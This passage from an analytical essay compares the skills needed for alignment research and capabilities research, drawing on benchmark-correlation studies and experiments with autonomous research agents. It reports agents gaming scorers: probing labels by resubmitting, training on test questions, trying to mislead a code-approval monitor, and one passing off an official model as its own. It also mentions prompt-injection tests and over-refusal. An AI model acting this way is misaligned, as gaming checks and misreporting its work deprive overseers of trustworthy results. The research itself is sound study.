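Safety researchers had mostly worried in theory until H3 gave them a real example to argue about. Some concluded that publishing interpretability research may do more harm than good. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and capabilities problems are easier, so a general finding about how models work will probably help capabilities first.

Others replied that none of the capability gains previously credited to interpretability had reached the best models. Most improvements to neural networks stop helping as models grow. Mamba weakened this reply, since it matched Transformers in training efficiency and its designers also drew on the induction-head work. Even a poor record is limited reassurance, because a single lasting idea could outweigh all the rest.

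The claim that easier problems benefit more is also open to doubt. If capabilities researchers already have twenty ways to make a model cheaper, they may gain little from another, while alignment researchers who have no reliable way to detect deception could gain a great deal from their first. Some supporters of open publication add that a thriving academic field needs researchers to share their work, and that this matters more than occasional spillover into capabilities research.

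One proposed compromise is to aim the research more narrowly. Olsson and colleagues explored how Transformers work in general, so their results were useful to anyone building one. A detector for deceptive answers is much less useful to someone who wants cheaper training. But even a narrow study of how models recognise safety tests could help someone train a model to recognise them better. Narrow work can also miss problems that nobody knew to look for, which is a large part of the case for exploratory research.

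### Explaining a mechanism and building one

The induction-head paper and the H3 paper share no authors, so the finding reached the H3 work through publication. The similarity of their methods is therefore better evidence of a shared skill than the influence of one paper on the other. Olsson and colleagues started with trained models and worked out the steps two heads take to complete a pattern. Fu and colleagues followed that account to write out how two attention layers solve associative recall, then chose weights by hand that would let an H3 layer do the same. Both groups had to break an ability into steps, match each step to a part of the model, and devise a small test that the model would fail if a part were missing.

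An AI assistant that learned to do this well could help with either project. The Stanford group also needed to program graphics chips efficiently, a skill that interpretability researchers working on small models mostly don't need. A safety team would need to work out whether a model that learns from its context could pick up a dangerous aim from that context, and what evidence would reveal it, which wasn't necessary for building H3.

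## Whether safety scores rise with general capability

RLHF and the research on induction heads are only two cases, and others might have suggested more or less overlap. Benchmark scores are broader evidence, because researchers can compare dozens of models and see whether the more capable ones are also safer. The scores measure how safely a model behaves, not how well it could do safety research. But they show which safety goals people can measure separately from capability, and how much models have differed in anything other than being better or worse overall.

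### A single score for capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried about developers presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. A larger model often scores higher on a "safety" benchmark even if nobody has tried to make it safer. To find out which benchmarks have this problem, they tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which had only been pretrained. Their method has five steps.

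1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics.

2. Put the columns on the same scale. Subtracting a column's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives scores *z*, where 1 means one standard deviation better than the average model.

3. Find the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the 12 columns that varies most from model to model, when the squares of the weights have to add up to 1.

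4. Use that sum as the model's capability score:

   capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

If the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The chat models' actual scores ranged from −7.56 to 4.85.

5. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with safer behaviour always counting as higher, and calculate how well the two orders agree. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

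The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' capability scores and 78.3% in the base models'. These percentages mostly reflect how strongly the 12 benchmarks correlate with each other. If every pair had a correlation of *r*, the first component would account for (1 + 11*r*)/12 of the variance. The average correlation between pairs was 0.675 for chat models, which gives 70%.

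For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

### Which safety scores follow capability

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
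| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeping to a rule when a user tries to get round it | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite a jailbreak | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
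| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.93 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely reflect general capability and the amount of computation used in training. The tests at the top of the table mostly measure what a model knows or how good its answers are, while most of those lower down measure what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for ethics benchmarks but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation with capability. On the bias benchmark BBQ, that correlation was 0.77 when the text contained the answer, but −0.37 when it didn't and a model had to avoid guessing from stereotypes.

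The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of two terms:

average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. For the square root of the first term alone, the figure was 0.20. (On two other question sets it was 0.39 and 0.48, so even this measure isn't always below the 0.40 cut-off.)

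Ren and colleagues were looking for scores that a developer could raise just by building a bigger model, so strong negative correlations didn't worry them. But a safety score with a correlation of −0.88 is as closely tied to capability as one with a correlation of 0.88. The WMDP result shows little more than that capable models know more biology. Only the benchmarks near the middle of the table measure something that capability doesn't predict well.

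Jailbreak resistance is less correlated with general capability in chat models than in base models. Base models have had no training to refuse, so a weak one may seem safe only because it can't write a useful answer to a harmful request. Developers gave their chat models different amounts and kinds of refusal training, which probably weakened the correlation.

### Newer models and agents

The chat models in *Safetywashing* date from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest of them is far behind the models of 2026. In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. These findings held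 both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

Refusal was an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and tests of this over-refusal did not resemble any group of capability tests.

Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored, such as by multiple choice or by an AI judge, predicted its correlations with other benchmarks better than its intended subject did. ETHICS and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA may therefore look like capability tests partly because most capability tests have a similar format. Some of Ren and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. When chat models wrote their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, the correlation between truthfulness and capability fell from 0.81 to 0.33. But a model could get credit for truth by saying "I have no comment",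 and the correlation was 0.73 when answers had to be both true and informative. MT-Bench also uses written answers and an AI judge, yet it tracks capability closely, so format can't be the whole explanation.

Safety scores vary together less than capability scores do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. How strictly a model refused was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the factor behind TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.

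The evidence on agents is similar, though the samples are small. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among about 20 models, knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and only 0.08 with jailbreak resistance. With about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for jailbreak resistance, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

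Wang and colleagues' results show how much a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, they seemed to find a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was only 0.02. A quarter of randomly chosen sets of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The comparison of developers is more informative about training. Differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation left after adjusting for knowledge in the blackmail and leaking test, and over half in the jailbreak test. This is what we would expect if developers can change how safely a model behaves without changing much of what it knows. It doesn't prove that safety training caused the differences, because companies differ in many ways and a knowledge score may miss some of what agents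 can do.

Newer agents also show that "safety" isn't one thing that a developer can simply turn up. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least likely to break rules in order to meet a target, but it fell for every planted instruction in AgentDojo, a test in which agents read text containing hidden commands. Grok 4.20 was the most willing to carry out harmful tasks and the least vulnerable in AgentDojo. Overall agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. (Ten of the 12 models scored zero on one of the tests, which left it little chance to agree with anything.)

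### What remains beyond the general factor

The first principal component in *Safetywashing* is an example of a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one in newer data, where it accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories, so models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others.

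Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. Across a more varied set of benchmarks, the first component explained about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The second component separated models that were good at agentic tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

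The number of dimensions researchers find also depends on the tests and statistical method they use. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers 60 models and 44 tasks, identifies several stable skills rather than centring on one general factor.

The post from Epoch AI offers two explanations for a strong general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train them all at once because customers want them all. The two worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores, but the training differential would be close to zero in a deep world and could be large in a contingent one. The post treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional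 at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, though they might buy it even if the resulting skills carried over to other tasks.

Safety scores and general capability may also rise together because both depend on a third factor, even if improving one doesn't improve the other. Among children aged 6 to 16, height and vocabulary rise together because both rise with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make her taller. Similarly, newer language models have usually had more computation and better data than older ones, which raises most of their scores together. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason. The models sampled in *Safetywashing* range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters.

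Human preference rises with capability across models, as the MT-Bench result shows, but targeted training can produce exceptions. Contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3. Correlations across existing models reflect what developers have done so far and shouldn't be read as limits.

### From safe behaviour to safety research

The low correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability is no evidence that research on jailbreaks takes unusual skills. A model that is easy to jailbreak might still be excellent at designing defences against jailbreaks.

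R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, is closer to a research task. A model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe, much as a safety researcher might when reviewing transcripts. Among 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. These correlations make R-Judge look more like ETHICS than like jailbreak resistance, and suggest that a model's ability to analyse safety problems may rise with its general ability even where its own safety doesn't. The ability to avoid flagging safe records had much weaker correlations, 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA. Both results come from one benchmark and a small group of models, and reading transcripts is a small part of research, so tests of whole research projects would be better evidence.

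The correlations can also help developers choose rewards when training an AI agent to do alignment research. Suppose a developer rewards the agent for raising other models' scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The agent could succeed by finding a better pretraining recipe, and would then be learning capabilities research. A better recipe would probably do little for jailbreak resistance, so rewarding the agent for improving jailbreak resistance would push it towards methods more specific to safety. The developer would also have to penalise over-refusal, or the agent could get a high score by training models to refuse everything. Even then, much of what the agent learned would be useful in both alignment and capabilities research.

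## AI agents tested on both kinds of research

In 2026, several groups tested how much research AI agents could do on their own. Two overlapping teams at Anthropic gave agents alignment problems, an academic group had agents raise small models' scores on capability benchmarks, and another group gave agents open-ended questions from unpublished papers. None of them set out to compare alignment research with capabilities research.

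### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having a weak model label training examples for a stronger one, which then has to outperform the weak model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6.

The main task was to judge which of two chat replies people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

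PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% after training on the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.23.

That was also the best PGR that two of the researchers achieved in seven days of tuning four methods from earlier papers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The agents started with an advantage, because they had the code for the methods that the researchers had already tuned.

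Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, sent its predictions to a server that returned a score, and posted its findings to a shared forum. Wen and colleagues got much better results when they gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without these directions, most of the agents pursued the same few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. The agents performed worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps.

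One of the stranger methods the agents found, with a PGR of 0.75, compares examples by how the student represents them internally. It favours examples whose labels match those of similar examples, discards half of the data, and trains on the rest. The method isn't specific to supervising powerful AI, and a company training a spam filter on cheap, error-ridden labels would want something similar. The task counts as alignment research mainly because of people's reasons for choosing it, and an agent that gets better at it is learning to do fairly ordinary machine learning.

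The agents' top method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn a strong enough signal from the model, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on.

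The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. On the coding task, the student was supposed to learn from its teacher which programs were correct, but agents ran the programs to find out. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

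### Reducing ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of alignment problems. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

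Four agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any outcome. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end graphics chip, and submitted it for scoring. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to train on benchmark data.

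For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Fractions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't get a good score by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another.

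For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and on almost every setting of an audit that uses another model to generate new scenarios and test the trained model over several turns. These tests matter because the leaderboard alone would exaggerate the gains. If 150 methods each had a true accuracy of about 50% on a 200-question test, and their errors were independent, the highest score would be expected to be about 9 percentage points above that level by luck.

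The check for lost capability was fairly loose. It used 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K school mathematics problems, and 200 IFEval tests of following precise instructions. A method failed the check only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, the check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. The winning methods mostly left MMLU and GSM8K scores unchanged or higher, but IFEval scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's description of the methods as "preserving capability", in a figure caption in the web version, is therefore too strong.

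To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and use AI to search for papers, but the concept had to be their own. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

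The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't fix a poor setting and try again. But the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though some of those ideas might have needed only small changes. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could search for promising methods for people to refine.

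Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, in 30 runs of each kind. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting directions had helped in the weaker-teacher experiment. The literature survey, which all of these agents had, may already have supplied much of what the human ideas would have added. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in one experiment on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

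Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitoring program. (Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.) Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues excluded all 39.

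They also tried a more realistic version, in which a model helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best needed only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's audit score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive if the audit is a good measure of alignment, but the agents were optimizing for that same audit.

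### Raising capability scores

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a similar problem in capabilities research. An agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target benchmark, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, another high-end chip. It gets no starter code or training data. The four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, science, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into a correctly formatted command to another program).

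The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Progress was fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before, reached only 9.9%. These figures date from March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

Much of the gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Base models often give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the base models averaged 18.1%. They expect that agents could reach about 30% mostly by fixing such problems, but would need more advanced methods to get close to the official versions.

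The gains in Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* were very uneven, although the paper describes the average as reflecting broad competence at post-training. With Opus 4.6, function calling rose from 1.5% to 75.9%, which accounts for about a third of the overall gain under the benchmark's weights. Competition mathematics rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the score of 25.5% on graduate-level science was barely better than guessing.

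Agents sometimes train a model to outscore its developer's official version on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent only had to improve the score on that one test, whereas Google was building a model for general use.

Almost every agent relied on supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). A few Claude agents followed it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The agents spent most of their effort finding and cleaning data, adjusting settings and fixing errors. In one run, an agent lost nearly six hours to a training job that was far too long, then cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 so that the next attempt would finish.

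Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for rule-breaking and gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. In an audit of newly added agents, it flagged 23 runs for training on test questions or close copies. Opus 4.6, the best performer, had 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems and changed only the function names. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

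The 12 flags in 84 runs can't be compared directly with the 2.4% in the alignment study. Chen and colleagues had a program approve the code before training began, which would have stopped some of this behaviour. They also counted each method separately and treated resubmitting an unchanged method as cheating. The two studies used different models. Neither study shows that agents are more honest when they work on alignment.

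### The same loop with a different score

| Step | Chen and colleagues: reducing an alignment failure | Rank and colleagues: raising a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Each of five agents reads the survey and the others' results, then picks a method | One agent searches the web and picks a method |
| Code | The agent writes a complete training program, which a monitor must approve | The agent writes everything from scratch, and a judge checks it afterwards |
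| Train | About 30 minutes on one chip for each method, starting from a model that already follows instructions | As many runs as fit into ten hours on one chip, starting from a base model |
| Score | Three to five safety benchmarks, with a check for lost capability | One capability benchmark |
| Repeat | Up to 48 hours, or until results stop improving | Until ten hours are up or the agent stops |

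Apart from the score, most of the differences in the table are choices about how to run the experiment. Rank and colleagues could have used five agents and a forum, and Chen and colleagues could have used one agent and a ten-hour limit, without changing which kind of research they were testing. In both studies, an agent has to find a plausible method in the literature, write working training code, notice when a run has gone wrong, and decide what to change.

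The two tasks differ little, as their use of GSM8K shows. The benchmark is one of the seven targets in PostTrainBench and one of the three capability checks in the alignment study. Chen and colleagues' agents try to make a model harder to jailbreak without lowering its GSM8K score. If they were told instead to raise the score without making the model easier to jailbreak, they would be doing capabilities research, but they could keep the same tools and most of their work would stay the same.

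Some of the knowledge they draw on would change. For jailbreaks, the alignment agents combined fine-tuning with an interpretability method that finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing, then edits the model along it. This method doesn't help with school mathematics. But for power-seeking, 95% of the methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly with direct preference optimization, a standard alternative to RLHF that doesn't need a separate reward model. Developers use it for many purposes. Rank and colleagues found only one attempt to use it in PostTrainBench, but their agents were older and started from base models, so this is weak evidence about what capabilities research needs.

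In the alignment study, Chen and colleagues, not the agents, did the work that seems most specific to alignment. Before the agents started, the researchers had decided what would count as each failure and which benchmarks measured it. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that it brought out the behaviour itself and not a misunderstanding of the test. They also had to distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because a user tells it to, since fixing one might not fix the other. An alignment researcher building a deception detector has to make the same kind of decision.

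Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with solutions that could be judged by a score, and contrasted them with the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The close match with PostTrainBench is therefore good evidence that measurable alignment work and post-training for capability use much the same skills, but it shows much less about alignment research as a whole.

The results also don't show which kind of research agents do better, because the human comparisons were very different. Agents were well behind in PostTrainBench, where they had ten hours on one chip and were compared with official models that took expert teams and thousands of chip-hours. They beat people in the alignment studies, where they were compared with two people who tuned existing methods for a week, and with researchers who had a day to write down an idea and no chance to test it.

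The scores are on different scales too. The best agent in PostTrainBench closed about 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones, since (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36. A PGR of 0.97 is much higher, but it means nearly matching a small model trained on correct labels. In Chen and colleagues' study, a score of 1 means the model never shows the failure on the tests. Nobody knows whether closing a third of the gap is harder on one scale than on another.

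The agents and budgets differed as well. Chen and colleagues used a newer Claude model than any in PostTrainBench and gave a team of five up to two days. Wen and colleagues used Opus 4.6, the top model in PostTrainBench, but gave nine agents a total of 800 hours. With that much time and that many agents, Opus 4.6 might have done considerably better on the capability benchmarks.

### Open-ended questions

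In all three studies, the agents were trying to raise a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. The study took a central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have found the answers online. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus money for chips, to write its own paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

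One paper studied whether researchers can break down a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a model's persona affects how likely it is to cheat or act without permission. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The agent had to design a detector that, without being given the right answers, warns users when such a model has become less accurate on new data.

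Both papers got clear rejections, with the personas paper scoring 2 and the tables paper scoring 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, although people had to patch a fault in the software that ran the agents. The reviewers liked the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. Most of the problems came from what the agents did with those hypotheses.

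The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on small experiments, and decided to write a paper arguing that its goal was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this step "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

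Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol running on OpenAI's own software. The agent made better use of real data but again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing original. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the one it chose.

These results may be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. But the personas agent rated its own final paper below the acceptance standard, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, so there seems little reason to doubt the rejections. It is less clear how far results from two papers apply to research in general.

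This is also the closest anyone seems to have come to testing the same agent on both kinds of research. The model, budget and instructions were the same, and only one of the questions was about safety. The scores of 2 and 1 can't be meaningfully compared, because each is for a single paper and they came from different reviewers. The question about tables is also not typical capabilities research, because a detector that warns users about unreliable predictions makes a model safer to use without making it more capable. Work on such a detector might count as alignment research under a broad definition.

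The agent failed in similar ways on both questions. It gave up on good hypotheses because of weak evidence and couldn't work out which criticisms mattered. Capabilities researchers also need to know when an experiment is too small to rule something out. If this is the judgement that agents lack, they lack a skill that both fields need, and training that improved it would help both.

Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that did well on the ten alignment failures. It found methods that worked on tests it had never seen when it had a clear score and a good survey to start from, but without a score it failed on both a safety question and a more general one. Two papers are too few to settle this, but they suggest that agents' success at research depends more on having a reliable score than on whether the research is about alignment.

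### What a matched test would need

No published study appears to have run the same agents on matched sets of alignment and capabilities tasks. An easy way to do so would be to swap the target and the check in Chen and colleagues' system, whose code is public. One team of agents would reduce jailbreaks while holding GSM8K scores steady, and an identical team would raise GSM8K scores while holding jailbreak resistance steady. Both teams would start from the same model, with the same literature budget, number of attempts and frequency of feedback. Researchers could repeat this with other pairs of benchmarks and with agents from several developers.

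They would need quite a lot of pairs. Suppose each agent gets a score from 0 to 1 on each task, and scores within each kind of research have a standard deviation of 0.25. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks of each kind is about

*n* = 7.84 × 2 × 0.25² × (1 − ρ) / 0.1²

where ρ is the correlation between an agent's scores on the two tasks in a pair. If the pairing is no help (ρ = 0), this comes to 98 tasks of each kind. If the tasks are well matched and ρ is 0.5, 49 pairs are enough. Two papers, or even ten failures and seven benchmarks, are far too few to detect a difference of this size.

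Measuring the tasks' difficulty on a common scale would be the expensive part. The obvious measure is how long skilled people take to reach a given result, provided that they have the same chips as the agents and can see their scores and try again. Rank and colleagues put the cost of chips at up to $30 for each ten-hour task, so about 100 tasks would cost up to $3,000 per agent. Paying two people to spend eight hours on each task would cost $240,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid, and eight hours may not be enough for the harder tasks.

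Researchers would also have to include work without a score, such as choosing what to measure or deciding whether a result supports a claim. They could give agents questions from unpublished papers in both fields and have several experts grade the answers without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. To measure a training differential, they would have to run the whole set of tasks before and after a course of training.

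But if alignment researchers do get slower and less reliable feedback, matching the tasks so that both groups of agents get equally good feedback removes one of the main differences between the fields. The matched pairs would show whether the skills differ under the same conditions. To find out how much agents would help each field in practice, researchers would also need to test them on a sample of real projects, with whatever feedback each project offers.

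## Training experiments on separating skills

Besides testing finished agents, researchers have trained models to lack knowledge of virology, to solve mathematics problems, or to predict which research idea will work, then checked what else changed. In these experiments, no one trained a model for alignment research and then tested it on capabilities research, but the results still give some idea of which abilities are easy to separate.

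### Leaving virology out of pretraining

The simplest way to keep a model from learning a subject is to delete the relevant text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 specialist documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the strict version, they deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last stage of pretraining and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and the unfiltered text.

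O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, where always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense didn't noticeably fall.

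The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on specialist biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models treated after pretraining, whose safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such treatment, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It stopped working even when the retraining used only ordinary Wikipedia text.

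But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run many more. They think the main obstacle would be getting good text to train on, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also did little to stop models from answering well when they were given a paper's abstract that contained the answer. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

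Other groups had filtered toxic writing out of their training data and sometimes got models that were easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. This is a guess that fits a handful of results. If it is right, filtering is much better suited to removing knowledge than to removing habits of work.

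### Separating medicine from biology

Virology is an easy case because few other tasks need it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. Their method marks individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about cells may include one sentence on drug doses, and a document-level filter would have to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford either stopped the model from learning to predict the marked tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank.

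The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other sciences. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

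So even neighbouring subjects can be largely separated, as long as someone can tell almost word by word which subject a text belongs to. Rathi and Radford could define medical content and train a classifier to find it, but a line of Python that loads a model and measures its loss can't be classified as either alignment or capabilities research.

### Putting knowledge in removable modules

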